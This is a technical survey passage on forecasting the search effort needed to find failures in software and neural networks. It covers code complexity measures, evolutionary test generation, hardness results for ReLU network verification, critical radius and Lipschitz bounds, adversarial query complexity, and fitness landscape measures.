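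Voas estimated the three probabilities by injecting artificial faults and counting how often each step occurred per attempt, then multiplied the averages. As Guglielmo notes, the injected faults are a small sample of all possible faults, and the method needs a very large number of inputs even for a program that solves quadratic equations. Because it requires so many runs, it isn't a structural measure. But the model does explain why structure could matter. The layout of the code affects how many conditions an input must satisfy to reach a given line, and how many later operations might hide a wrong value. Partly to save computing time, most researchers turned from Voas's experiments to measures they could calculate from the code alone.

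### Counting paths through a program

The best known of these measures is cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe introduced in 1976. To calculate it, one draws the program as a graph. Each node is a block of instructions that always run together, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. For a connected graph with E edges and N nodes,

V(G) = E − N + 2.

The result is the number of linearly independent paths through the program. Here is a short program with six blocks, adapted from an example that Ferrer, Chicano and Alba (2013), in *Estimating software testing complexity*, use:

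1. If x < 0 or y < 2, go to block 2. Otherwise go to block 3.
2. Do some work and go to block 6.
3. Check a second condition. If it holds, go to block 4. Otherwise go to block 5.
4. Do some work and go to block 5.
5. Do some work and go to block 6.
6. Stop.

The edges are 1→2, 1→3, 2→6, 3→4, 3→5, 4→5 and 5→6, so V(G) = 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. If every decision in a program has two outcomes, V(G) is the number of decisions plus one.

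The formula does not depend on how the decisions are arranged. Three decisions in a row give a complexity of 4, and so do three decisions nested inside one another. Suppose each decision checks whether a different input variable equals a particular value, which happens for one random input in 16. If the decisions come in a row, a random search needs 16 tries on average to satisfy each one. If they are nested, the innermost block runs only when all three conditions hold, which takes 16³ = 4,096 tries on average.

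Ferrer, Chicano and Alba (2010) explain in *Correlation Between Static Measures and Code Coverage in Evolutionary Test Data Generation* that nesting also hampers searches that use feedback. To satisfy a condition such as x = 7, a search can reduce the distance between x and 7 step by step. But the program doesn't evaluate an inner condition until the outer one is true, so until then the search has no distance to reduce for the inner condition. Searching for a classifier's failures is similarly difficult when its scores are flat.

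### Code measures and evolutionary test generation

Evolutionary test generators for software usually aim at branch coverage, the share of decision outcomes that a set of tests executes. Coverage corresponds only to the first of Voas's three steps. A test can execute a faulty line without producing a wrong output, so a measure that forecasts coverage may still forecast failures poorly.

*Structural performance measure of evolutionary testing applied to worst-case timing* (2000) describes an early attempt at a structural forecast, for programs that must finish within a time limit. An evolutionary search can look for a program's longest running time, but the tester can't tell how close the longest time found is to the true maximum. The paper therefore proposes a measure, calculated from the source code, to indicate how well the search is likely to have done. The measure worked for many example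 programs but not for some whose complexity was hard to capture.

In *Evaluating Evolutionary Testability with Software-Measurements* (2004), Lammermann, Baresel and Wegener, at the car maker DaimlerChrysler, investigated whether structural complexity measures can show if evolutionary testing suits a particular program. They returned to the subject in *Evaluating evolutionary testability for structure-oriented testing with software measurements* (2008). *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues, 2023) describes their method as ranking pieces of procedural code by the coverage achieved on them, ranking them again by a measure such as lines of code or cyclomatic complexity, and comparing the two rankings. Because this method compares only ranks, it can't show how many tests a program needs.

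Testers had a practical reason to want such a measure. *Benefits of software measures for evolutionary white-box testing* (2005) discusses the problem that evolutionary search sometimes finds no test data for a branch. That result doesn't show whether the branch is unreachable or just hard to reach. Similarly, a censored run doesn't show whether a network has failures.

In a 2013 study, Ferrer and colleagues measured how the structure of 2,600 artificial Java programs relates to branch coverage. They built 800 of the programs so that every branch is reachable; the other 1,800 may contain unreachable branches. A random generator and two evolutionary ones tested each program 30 times, with a limit of 150,000 test cases. The table shows rank correlations between structural properties and branch coverage for the random generator and the genetic algorithm, one of the two evolutionary generators.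 A negative value means that programs with more of the measured property tended to receive less coverage.

| Measure | Random, 800 programs | Genetic, 800 programs | Random, 1,800 programs | Genetic, 1,800 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | −0.07 | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Decisions per line of code | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.47 |
| Nesting depth | −0.43 | −0.38 | −0.59 | −0.55 |
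| Branch coverage expectation | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Cyclomatic complexity was a poor predictor, and nesting depth was a much better one. Among the 1,800 programs, the genetic algorithm covered an average of 83% of the branches at a nesting depth of 1 and 45% at a depth of 7. But the standard deviation at depth 7 was 21 percentage points, so depth alone gives only a rough forecast for any one program.

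The last measure in the table, branch coverage expectation, is Ferrer and colleagues' own. Without running the program, they assign a probability of 1/2 to an order comparison such as x < 0 and 1/16 to an equality. In the six-block program, the first condition joins two order comparisons with "or", so its probability is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, and a quarter of random runs reach block 3. If the second condition has the same form, 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of runs go from block 3 to block 5, and a random search needs 16 tests on average to take that step. Branch coverage expectation is the average probability of the steps that fewer than half of runs take. For this program it is (1/4 + 3/16 + 1/16 + 3/16 + 1/4) / 5 = 3/16.

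The measure does well because it is almost a calculation of the search effort itself, at least for a random search. It also has weaknesses because it is computed without running the program. Ferrer and colleagues chose the value 1/16 in a preliminary tuning phase, and their model ignores dependencies between conditions. It gives x² < 0 a probability of one half, though no value of x satisfies it. For one program, they found that the predicted growth of coverage was close to the actual growth under random testing, but too optimistic above about 90% coverage.

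They also tried ten real programs, such as one that classifies triangles. For these, how well branch coverage expectation predicted coverage depended on the search method. The rank correlation was 0.76 for random testing and 0.77 for the genetic algorithm, both significant for ten programs, but −0.01 for the other evolutionary generator, an evolution strategy. Ferrer and colleagues suggest that this generator failed on a few difficult branches, which an average over branches hides.

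### A map of a thousand Java classes

Neelofar and colleagues studied real code on a larger scale, using about 1,100 Java classes, the units that make up a Java program. Of these, 832 came from SF110, a collection of 110 open-source projects, and 266 came from a library of data structures. The researchers gave each of six test generators 120 seconds per class and averaged branch coverage over ten repetitions.

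They began with 76 structural features, removed near-duplicates, and kept only those whose rank correlation with coverage was at least 0.3 in absolute value for one or more generators. Of the nine features in the final analysis, efferent coupling, the number of other classes on which a class depends, had the strongest correlations with coverage, from −0.53 to −0.57 across the six generators. Correlations ranged from −0.40 to −0.49 for lines of code and from −0.28 to −0.36 for average cyclomatic complexity. Squaring −0.57 gives 0.32, so the best single feature accounts for at most about a third of the variation in the coverage ranks.

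Instance space analysis then places every class on a two-dimensional map. It chooses the coordinates so that the features and the coverage change as steadily as possible across the map. Neelofar and colleagues marked the area where each generator came within 5% of the best coverage any generator achieved. This area took up 63.7% of the map for MOSA, which pursues all uncovered branches at once, and 1.3% for random testing, whose area lay mostly among classes with little nesting and few error-handling blocks. Every generator did badly on long classes with high coupling and many error-handling blocks. In another part of the map, the researchers could not connect the features to the results.

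Some of the effect of size may come from the experimental design. Every class had the same 120 seconds, so a class with more branches had less time for each one. Neelofar and colleagues suggest this may be why small classes were covered well even when their coupling was high. A comparison of networks under a fixed time limit would have a similar problem.

The sample also excludes SF110 classes with a cyclomatic complexity below 3, which are mostly trivial to test, and classes that read files or databases, which the researchers' tool could not handle. The researchers note that other features or another definition of good performance could change the map. Their results are correlations and maps, which don't show how large a forecast's errors would be on unseen classes.

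Zakeri-Nasrabadi and Parsa (2022) come closer to such a forecast. They trained and tested a model on 23,886 Java classes, using 262 code measures to predict a testability score, and it achieved an R² of 0.68. The mean squared error was 0.03, so a typical error was about 0.17 on a score with a standard deviation of about 0.3. This is strong evidence that many code measures together can forecast something useful about testing, even if each one alone is weak. But the study had about 90 classes for every measure. A study of neural networks with the same ratio would need about 90 trained networks for each structural measure, and would have to measure the search effort on all of them.

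### Whether complexity measures only track size

Critics often object that complexity measures mostly count lines of code indirectly. Stavtsev and Bugayenko (2024), in *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class*, compared the total cyclomatic complexity of each of 862,517 Java classes with its number of methods. The ordinary correlation was 0.79 and the rank correlation 0.59. They attribute the difference to classes with extreme values, which affect the ordinary correlation more. They also cite two studies that found a strong linear relationship between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code, and a third that found the relationship too weak to make cyclomatic complexity redundant.

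The problem is especially serious when researchers measure effort by the tests that programmers have written. Terragni, Salza and Pezzè (2020) describe studies that defined effort as the size and complexity of a class's test suite and found moderate correlations with code measures. But a long class tends to have a long test suite whether or not its faults are hard to find. In three Java projects, Guglielmo found that the measures that correlated with test effort were also closely related to code size. The studies he reviews disagree about measures less obviously related to size, such as a class's depth in the inheritance hierarchy, which only some find to be a good predictor. Because of such results, Guglielmo, Riboni and Denaro (2021), in *Towards Evidence-based Testability Measurements*, gave up correlations with code measures and assessed testability by generating tests.

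The objection doesn't rule out a structural forecast, because size is itself a structural measure. If larger programs were reliably harder to test, counting lines would be enough to forecast the effort. But in the 800 fully reachable programs of Ferrer and colleagues, cyclomatic complexity had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the number of source lines and almost none with the coverage from random testing. Nesting depth predicted coverage much better, although its correlation with source lines was only 0.18. In these programs, the arrangement of the decisions mattered more for coverage than the amount of code. The programs had only 33 to 150 lines, so the study could not have detected an effect that appears only in much larger ones.

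### The corresponding measures of a network

A neural network has no direct equivalent of nested decisions. The usual structural measures are input dimension, depth, width and parameter count. Another measure is based on the activation patterns of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind of unit. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. An activation pattern lists which units are on, meaning their sum is positive, and which are off. The network is a single linear function for all inputs with the same pattern, so patterns are somewhat like paths through a program.

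Take a network with inputs x and y, three ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, y), h₃ = max(0, x + y − 1), output = h₁ + h₂ − c·h₃.

The three ReLU units each have two weights and a constant, which makes nine parameters. The output has three weights and a constant (here zero), so the total is 13. The input dimension is 2, the width is 3, and there is one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output).

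Three units that can each be on or off have 2³ = 8 possible patterns, but the network can produce only seven. The units switch on or off along the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1. The first two lines cross and divide the plane into four regions. The third crosses each of them at a different point, so it passes through three of the four regions and splits each in two, which makes seven. The missing pattern has h₃ on and the other two units off, which would require x and y to be zero or less and their sum to be more than 1.

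More generally, k lines divide a plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 regions. For one layer of k units with d inputs, the limit is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d), which equals 2ᵏ when d is at least k. For 100 units that take in a 784-pixel image, this limit therefore excludes none of the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns.

The design sets these limits, but the number of patterns that actually occur depends on the weights and on which inputs the tester allows. If x and y must lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values do, only two of the seven patterns in the example cover any area, one with all three units on and one with h₃ off. A count of the patterns near a seed input therefore measures the trained network and is not a structural measure.

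The structural measures also tend to grow together, because depth and width both raise the parameter count and the number of possible patterns. Adding a hidden layer of 100 units after another layer of 100 adds 10,100 parameters (100 × 100 weights and 100 constants). If both layers have 200 units, the added layer has 40,200. A study that varies depth and width together therefore has the same problem as the studies of code size.

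A larger network could be harder or easier to search. More units give the function more places to bend, which could create more local optima and make the search harder, but could also create more failures and make it easier. Structural measures alone don't determine which effect is stronger.

### Worst-case hardness

Complexity theory links size to difficulty more definitely, by classifying problems according to how computing time must grow with the size of the input, here the description of the network. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists. The class co-NP contains the problems for which every "no" has a quickly checkable proof.

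*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) surveys and extends these results for networks. One basic problem is to decide whether every input in a given range leads to an output in a given range. For ReLU networks this problem is co-NP-complete, and one failing input proves that the answer is "no". Deciding whether a failing input exists is the same problem with the answers reversed, so it is NP-complete.

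Activation patterns explain both halves of this result. Within a single pattern, the network is a linear function, so linear programming, a standard method for problems made of linear inequalities, can quickly find any failure there. The hard part is finding which pattern contains a failure. The 13-parameter network has at most seven patterns to check, while a network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Practical verifiers rule out many patterns at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

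To prove that the problem is this hard, Wurm builds networks out of logical formulas. Each formula has n true-or-false variables and m clauses, such as "a or b or not c". Deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause is NP-complete. The corresponding network has n inputs, two hidden layers and 4n + 2m + 1 further nodes. If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. If some inputs are in between, the output is never higher than it would be after rounding each input to 0 or 1.

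With 50 variables and 200 clauses, the network has 601 nodes besides its inputs. If an output above 199 counts as a failure, the network has a failure exactly when some assignment satisfies all 200 clauses. A method that could quickly find failures in every network could therefore also quickly solve every such formula. These networks become harder as they gain inputs and their layers widen, but they always have two hidden layers. The proof therefore supports the view that size makes failures harder to find, but gives no reason to expect deeper networks to be harder than shallow ones.

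Such hardness survives small random changes to the weights, according to a result by Soltanalian that Wurm cites. Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight and constant and shows that no verifier that always gives the right answer can run in expected polynomial time, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised solution. This only partly answers the concern that the hardness depends on carefully chosen weights that training would never produce, because the networks that receive the noise may still be unlike trained ones.

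Difficulty also depends on what the tester wants to know about the network. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a network misbehave when added to an input. Deciding whether one exists means checking whether a single trigger works for all inputs. Wurm shows that when the trigger's values come from a fixed finite set, this problem is one level above ordinary verification in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. Both problems can involve the same network, so network size alone doesn't determine even the worst-case class.

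### From the worst case to a typical search

A worst-case result concerns the hardest network of each size, and other networks of that size can be easy. For example, Wurm's construction can turn two formulas, each with 50 variables and 200 clauses, into networks with the same input dimension, depth, width and number of nodes. Only one assignment satisfies every clause of the first formula, so a search that sets each input to 0 or 1 at random needs 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, queries on average. Every clause of the second formula contains the variable a, so setting a to true satisfies them all and the same search needs at most two queries on average. A guided search might do much better on the first network by trying to raise the number of satisfied clauses, but that would depend on the formula and the search, neither of which appears in the structural measures.

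Finding one failure is also a different task from proving that there are none. In the 13-parameter network, let x and y range from 0 to 1, and let an output below zero count as a failure. If c = 3, the network fails whenever x + y is greater than 1.5. These failures make up one-eighth of the square, so random search needs eight queries on average. If c = 2.1, failures make up 1/242 of the square and the average is 242 queries. If c = 2, there are no failures, so random search would never end.

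These three cases are about equally easy for a verifier that can read the weights, because each has only two linear functions to check. But the search effort ranges from eight queries to infinity, even though the parameter count, depth, width, input dimension and activation patterns are the same. Setting c just above 2 can make the failing share arbitrarily small, so a small network can require any amount of search. A very large network that fails on one input in a thousand still takes only 1,000 random queries on average.

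These examples show that structure can't determine search effort for arbitrary weights, but a forecast can be useful without covering every possible set of weights. Networks that a team trains in the same way on the same data vary far less than the networks in a complexity proof. Their failures might become rarer, or their scores flatter, in some regular way as width or depth increases. If so, a tester could forecast effort from size within that family, much as the code measures forecast coverage among similar programs. The forecast would have to be specific to a training method, since Zhang and colleagues found that effort differed greatly between networks with the same architecture but different training. Researchers would have to measure whether such a regularity exists, because the hard networks in the proofs come from logical formulas rather than from training.

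## The view that the trained function's geometry forecasts effort

Training sets a network's weights, which determine where the failures are and how the scores change on the way to them. Two networks can therefore match on every structural measure and still need very different amounts of search. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made networks of unchanged architecture an estimated 26 to 93 times as hard to search. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues trained each of several convolutional architectures in three ways, one conventional and two adversarial, and found that adversarial training could significantly increase how far an input has to move before the network misclassifies it. If the weights matter this much, a forecast should start from that distance and from the shape of the scores around the seed.

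### The critical radius

The critical radius of an input is the distance from it to the nearest input on which the network fails. Bosman and colleagues use almost the same quantity, the largest change that provably leaves the prediction correct. If the perturbation budget is smaller than the critical radius, there are no failures within it, and every run will be censored however long it lasts. If the budget is larger, failures exist, but the radius alone doesn't determine how many.

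For a linear classifier there is an exact formula. Let the score be w·x + b, with one class for positive scores and the other for negative ones. A change δ reaches the boundary when w·δ = −(w·x + b). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so ‖δ‖ must be at least |w·x + b|/‖w‖. A change that points straight along w, towards the boundary, needs exactly this length, so the critical radius is

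r = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Here ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and r is an l2 distance. For the l∞ distance, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights. The toy network used earlier to illustrate differential evolution had a margin of 0.9 − 0.7u₁ − 0.4u₂, so its critical radius at the seed is 0.9/0.806 = 1.12 in l2 and 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 in l∞. Since u₁ and u₂ are fractions of an l∞ budget, an l∞ radius below 1 means the budget is large enough to reach a failure. Doubling w and b doubles every score but leaves the radius unchanged, so a large margin alone does not show that the boundary is far away.

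### A lower bound from the scores

Real networks aren't linear, but a limit on how steeply their scores change gives a lower bound on the radius. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved. If the margin is 0.9 at the seed and L is 3, the margin can't reach zero within a distance of 0.3. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove the general form,

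critical radius ≥ min over j of gⱼ(x) / Lⱼ,

where gⱼ(x) is the correct class's lead over rival class j, and Lⱼ is the Lipschitz constant of that lead. For smooth scores, Lⱼ is the length of the steepest gradient in the region. Weng and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks, whose scores have kinks.

The 13-parameter network from the previous section shows how the bound compares with the true radius. Its output is h₁ + h₂ − c·h₃, its two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an output below zero is a failure. At the seed in the table, (0.4, 0.4), the output is 0.8 for all three values of c.

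| c | Mean queries for random search | Steepest slope | Lower bound | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2.83 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 2.1 | 242 | 1.56 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 2 | No failures | 1.41 | 0.57 | None |

The three networks have the same structural measures, yet both the radius and the bound rank them correctly. The bound is much less informative about magnitude. It hardly changes between c = 2.1, where the network has failures, and c = 2, where it has none.

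The bound is valid only if L holds over the whole distance. With c = 3, the slope is 1.41 everywhere within 0.1 of the seed, because h₃ is still off there. Dividing 0.8 by 1.41 gives 0.57, which is more than the true radius of 0.49. Weng and colleagues' local version of the theorem therefore caps the certified distance at R, the radius of the region in which L holds, so here it certifies only 0.1. But a constant for the whole input space, which researchers can get by multiplying the layers' constants, often gives a very loose bound.

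Large networks have no convenient formula for the steepest local slope, so Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling gradients at random points near the seed. They use the estimate to compute a score called CLEVER. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, explains that the largest sampled gradients follow a reverse Weibull distribution, whose estimated upper endpoint serves as L. The score is not a guarantee, because the samples can miss a narrow region with a steeper slope. On ImageNet classifiers including ResNet, Inception-v3 and MobileNet, the scores agreed with the sizes of the adversarial examples that strong attacks found. This is evidence that CLEVER tracks the critical radius, but the size of an adversarial example doesn't measure how many queries it took to find.

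### Distance and blind random search

For a search without feedback, distance can be converted into queries. Suppose each try takes a step of length e from the seed in a random direction, and the boundary is flat and lies at distance r. Only the part of the step that points straight at the boundary counts. In d dimensions, the squares of a direction's components add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and a typical component is about 1/√d. Its distribution is close to normal. The step therefore moves about eZ/√d towards the boundary, where Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and it succeeds if this is more than r. The probability is

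p ≈ Φ(−√d · r/e),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal draw is below t.

Suppose the distance to the boundary is a tenth of the step length, so r/e = 0.1. For an MNIST image, d = 784 and √d = 28, so p = Φ(−2.8), or about 1 in 390. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so p = Φ(−5.54), or about 1 in 67 million. Input dimension, a structural measure, has an enormous effect here, but only in combination with a distance that depends on the weights. If training had left the CIFAR-10 network's boundary half as far away, the chance would be about 1 in 360.

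In high dimensions, most directions run almost parallel to a classifier's decision boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that for a flat or gently curved boundary, the distance to it in a random direction is about √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of input dimensions. This is why a network can tolerate large random noise and still fail after a tiny change toward the nearest point on the boundary.

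The formula is a practical forecast only if the value of r is very accurate. At d = 3,072, raising r/e from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the chance from 1 in 67 million to about 1 in 1.8 billion, so a 10% error in the radius changes the forecast by a factor of more than 25. A lower bound that is 40% too small, like the first one in the table, would be useless here. The formula also assumes a flat boundary. If the nearest failures form a small isolated pocket, the critical radius may be the same, but a random step will hit them far less often.

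### What feedback changes

A search that compares scores can reach the boundary gradually, over many steps. Suppose the margin is linear, and the search takes random steps of length s from its current point, keeping only those that lower the margin. It keeps half of them. A kept step moves about 0.8s/√d towards the boundary on average, and nearly s sideways. The sideways movements point in random directions and partly cancel, so after k kept steps they add up to about s√k rather than sk.

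The search has to cover the distance r towards the boundary before its total displacement exceeds e. Choosing the longest steps that allow this gives a total of about

π · d · r²/e² queries.

With r/e = 0.1, guided search needs about 25 queries for an MNIST image and 97 for a CIFAR-10 image, while blind search needs about 390 queries for the MNIST image and 67 million for the CIFAR-10 image. Real margins are curved and noisy, so these figures are optimistic, but they show why feedback eliminates most of the queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with d·r²/e² in blind search but only in proportion to it in guided search.

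Doubling the radius still quadruples the number of queries, but errors in the radius now affect the forecast much less. If r is 10% too high, the forecast is about 21% too high, which is accurate enough for planning. The critical radius may therefore be more useful for forecasting guided searches, provided that the scores do guide them.

This estimate also helps to explain why input dimension predicted effort so poorly in the searches described earlier. Many of those searches use short encodings, which explore only some of the possible directions. According to *Robustness of classifiers*, if a search is confined to m directions chosen at random, the nearest boundary point it can reach is about √(d/m) times as far away as the nearest one overall, or 3.2 times as far for m = 300 and d = 3,072. In the linear estimate, the smaller dimension and the greater distance cancel, since replacing d by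 m and r by r√(d/m) leaves d·r²/e² unchanged. A short encoding therefore reduces the number of queries only if its directions are better than random, as squares are for convolutional networks.

### Counting the queries needed to locate the boundary

The estimates so far concern particular searches, but Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove a lower bound that applies to every search of a certain kind.

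One definition of query complexity assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the task, the distribution of inputs, the correct labels and the training algorithm. The attacker doesn't know the training examples or any random choices made in training, and so is uncertain where the decision boundary lies. The attacker may ask for the network's label on q inputs, choosing each one based on earlier answers. The attacker must then commit to a perturbation rule, which assigns every input a change of length at most ε. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half the errors that someone with full knowledge of the network could cause. The query complexity is the smallest q that allows success with a stated probability, 1 − κ.

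Now let P be the largest probability, over all the networks that training might have produced, that any one fixed rule succeeds. The theorem is

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

Głuch and Urbanke prove it with a decision tree:

1. Each question has two possible answers, so q questions lead to at most 2^q different sequences of answers.
2. The attacker has one rule ready for each sequence.
3. Each rule succeeds on at most a share P of the possible networks, so all the rules together succeed on at most 2^q · P of them.
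4. This total must be at least 1 − κ, which gives the bound.

Their version of steps 3 and 4 reaches the same formula using entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify an uncertain outcome. If no single rule works on more than one in a million of the possible networks, and κ = 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The more the boundary could vary between training runs, the smaller P is and the more queries the attacker needs.

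Głuch and Urbanke apply the theorem to two learning algorithms, one of which is the nearest-neighbour rule. It gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their task, the two classes lie on parallel line segments and the training set has about 2m examples. The boundary at any place depends only on the few examples nearby, so locating it in one place doesn't help locate it in another. An attacker therefore needs a number of queries proportional to m to come close to the greatest possible error. If the boundary between the same two classes is a straight line, however, two binary searches find two points on it, which determine the line, so the number of queries doesn't grow with m.

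The other algorithm trains a quadratic network, whose single hidden layer squares its weighted sums, to separate points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. The boundary is an ellipsoid, and because the task looks the same from every direction, the attacker can't know beforehand which way the ellipsoid is stretched. Głuch and Urbanke prove that in a simplified model, where the failures form one randomly rotated cap of a sphere, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to d. They conjecture that the actual network is no easier to attack, and they expect about d² queries to be enough, because roughly d² numbers describe the ellipsoid.

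This example is awkward for the view that structure forecasts effort. One such network had d = 500 inputs and h = 1,000 hidden units, and so d·h + 2 = 500,002 parameters. Any ellipsoid centred on the origin in 500 dimensions can be specified with only 125,250 numbers. Doubling the width to 2,000 would double the parameter count without allowing any new boundaries. Głuch and Urbanke still see a strong connection between query complexity and a classifier's degrees of freedom, and they describe its relation to the number of parameters as unfinished work.

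The theorem is of limited use for forecasting a tester's effort. The theorem's attacker has to find a rule that works on a large share of all vulnerable inputs, whereas a tester may need only one failure from one seed, which can take far fewer queries. The bound can also be small. In a related theorem, the bound is log₂(η/(3Cδ)), where δ is the ordinary error rate, η is the error rate under the best attack, and C limits how much more error-prone any one input can be than the average. This bound grows with the network's accuracy, but the quadratic network with 500 inputs had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, with about half its inputs within 0.18 of a failure, and even with C = 1 those figures give a minimum of only 64 queries. Finally, the entropy describes all the networks that a training procedure might produce, so the bound is the same for two networks from that procedure even if one is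 much harder to search.

### Measures of the search landscape

Researchers in optimisation describe the geometry that a search encounters as a fitness landscape. It consists of the set of candidates, a rule for which candidates are neighbours, and the fitness of each candidate. Changing the search's mutation step or objective changes the landscape even if the network stays the same.

Forrest and Jones (1995) introduced fitness-distance correlation, the correlation between candidates' fitness and their distance to the nearest optimum. When higher fitness is better, a correlation of −0.15 or below indicates a straightforward problem, because fitness rises as the search gets closer to an optimum. Values between −0.15 and 0.15 indicate a difficult problem, and higher values indicate a misleading one, where fitness rises as the search moves away. The signs are reversed for a search that lowers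 a margin. Forrest and Jones used the measure to predict how well genetic algorithms perform on problems whose optima are already known. Testers don't know where the failures are before they search, so the measure is better suited to explaining effort afterwards than to forecasting it.

Two other measures need only a random walk, in which each candidate is a small mutation of the one before. Autocorrelation compares the fitness at each step with the fitness s steps later:

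r(s) = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(fᵢ₊ₛ − f̄) / Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the average over the walk. Values near zero indicate a rugged landscape, with many local optima. Neutrality is the extent to which neighbours have equal fitness. One measure of it, the neutrality distance, is the longest run of equal values as a share of the walk. If the fitness values are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, the autocorrelation at one step is 0.10/0.28 = 0.36 and the neutrality distance is 2/6 = 0.33.

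How much a plateau hinders a search depends on the search's rules. *The Road to VEGAS* (2012) uses the term "portal" for a point on a plateau that has a better neighbour. Differential evolution can drift across a plateau until it reaches a portal, but Square Attack can't, because it rejects ties.

No published study seems to have computed these measures for failure searches in neural networks. The nearest evidence comes from test generation for ordinary software. Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt (2020), in *Causes and effects of fitness landscapes in unit test generation*, applied six landscape measures to 331 Java classes. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, repeated the study on 23 web services with 7,029 branches. They ran an evolutionary search and a random walk 30 times each, with 1,000 steps per run. They classed a branch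 as "easy" if both methods covered it in at least half of their runs, "hard" if neither did, and "search" if only the evolutionary search did.

| Group of branches | Autocorrelation, unit tests | Neutrality distance, unit tests | Autocorrelation, web services | Neutrality distance, web services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.652 | 0.114 | 0.763 | 0.651 |
| Search | 0.829 | 0.129 | 0.908 | 0.923 |
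| Hard | 0.898 | 0.516 | 0.981 | 0.980 |

In both studies, harder branches had flatter landscapes. Among the web services, the success rate had a rank correlation of −0.58 with both neutrality distance and autocorrelation. High autocorrelation mostly indicated flatness here, although it is normally a sign of a smooth landscape that is easy to search. Branches with more rugged landscapes were easier to cover.

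The groups fall in the same order in both studies, but the values differ. The average easy branch in a web service has a neutrality distance of 0.651, higher than the 0.516 of the average hard branch in the unit tests, so a forecast calibrated on one kind of software would be badly wrong on the other. The correlation of −0.58 is about as strong as the −0.57 for the best single code measure in Neelofar and colleagues' study of Java classes. This comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but it gives no sign that landscape measures forecast better than code structure does.

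Some of the correlation may be automatic, because a branch's fitness must change at least once during any walk that covers it. Sahin and colleagues also left out the censored cases, 2,008 branches that the methods reached but never covered. Each walk used as many evaluations as a run of the search it was meant to explain, although one walk measures all the branches of a program at once.

Landscape measures can also conflict. *Fitness Landscape Analysis of a Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search Space* (Tao and Bang, 2024) compares the landscapes for three image datasets in searches for accurate network designs, which is a different task from finding failures. By fitness-distance correlation, the ImageNet landscape was the most straightforward, but it also had the most local optima, 36 compared with 17 for CIFAR-10.

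### Cost and flat scores

Computing the critical radius exactly can take much longer than searching for a failure. Bosman and colleagues use a complete verifier, which proves whether a failure exists at a given perturbation size, and narrow the range with a form of binary search. They test several sizes in parallel because some of the proofs run out of time or memory. But complete verification still required too much computation to give dependable results for their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Adversarial training generally increased the computation needed, so the radius tends to be hardest to compute for the networks where a search is also likely to take long. The worst-case hardness results rule out a method that is fast on every network, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly.

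CLEVER avoids the proofs, but it needs gradients. A tester who can see only the scores would have to estimate the gradients, which takes many queries for large images. CLEVER is practical for someone who has the network's weights but prefers a gradient-free search, perhaps because the objective has no usable derivative. Such a tester might not need the exact radius, because the ranking of networks would still be right if CLEVER underestimated the radius by a similar factor on each one.

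Flat scores are a more serious problem, because the radius does not measure flatness. Two networks with d = 3,072 can have exactly the same failures, beyond a flat boundary at distance 1 from the seed, but different margins. On the first, the margin falls steadily from 0.9 at the seed to zero at the boundary. On the second, it stays at 0.9 up to a distance of 0.99 and then drops. If the search may move up to a distance of 10, a guided search needs about 97 queries on the first network. On the second, it has almost no guidance and needs tens of millions, as a blind search would.

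The Lipschitz bound ranks these two networks in the wrong order. The steepest slope is 0.9 on the first and 90 on the second, so the bounds are 1 and 0.01. The second network's boundary therefore appears a hundred times closer, although that network is far harder to search. Fitness-distance correlation doesn't reliably expose the problem either, because *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) points out that Forrest and Jones did not aim to capture neutrality with it.

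A different objective can sometimes remove a plateau. Sahin and colleagues traced most of the plateaus in their web services to true-or-false conditions and checks for missing values. Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser (2021), in *Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables to Improve the Guidance*, rewrote programs so that true-or-false variables also record how close they are to changing. This gave the search better guidance on the affected branches, but these were so few that overall coverage hardly improved. For a classifier, a search can avoid the plateau around the seed by starting from an input that already fails, as some label-only methods do.

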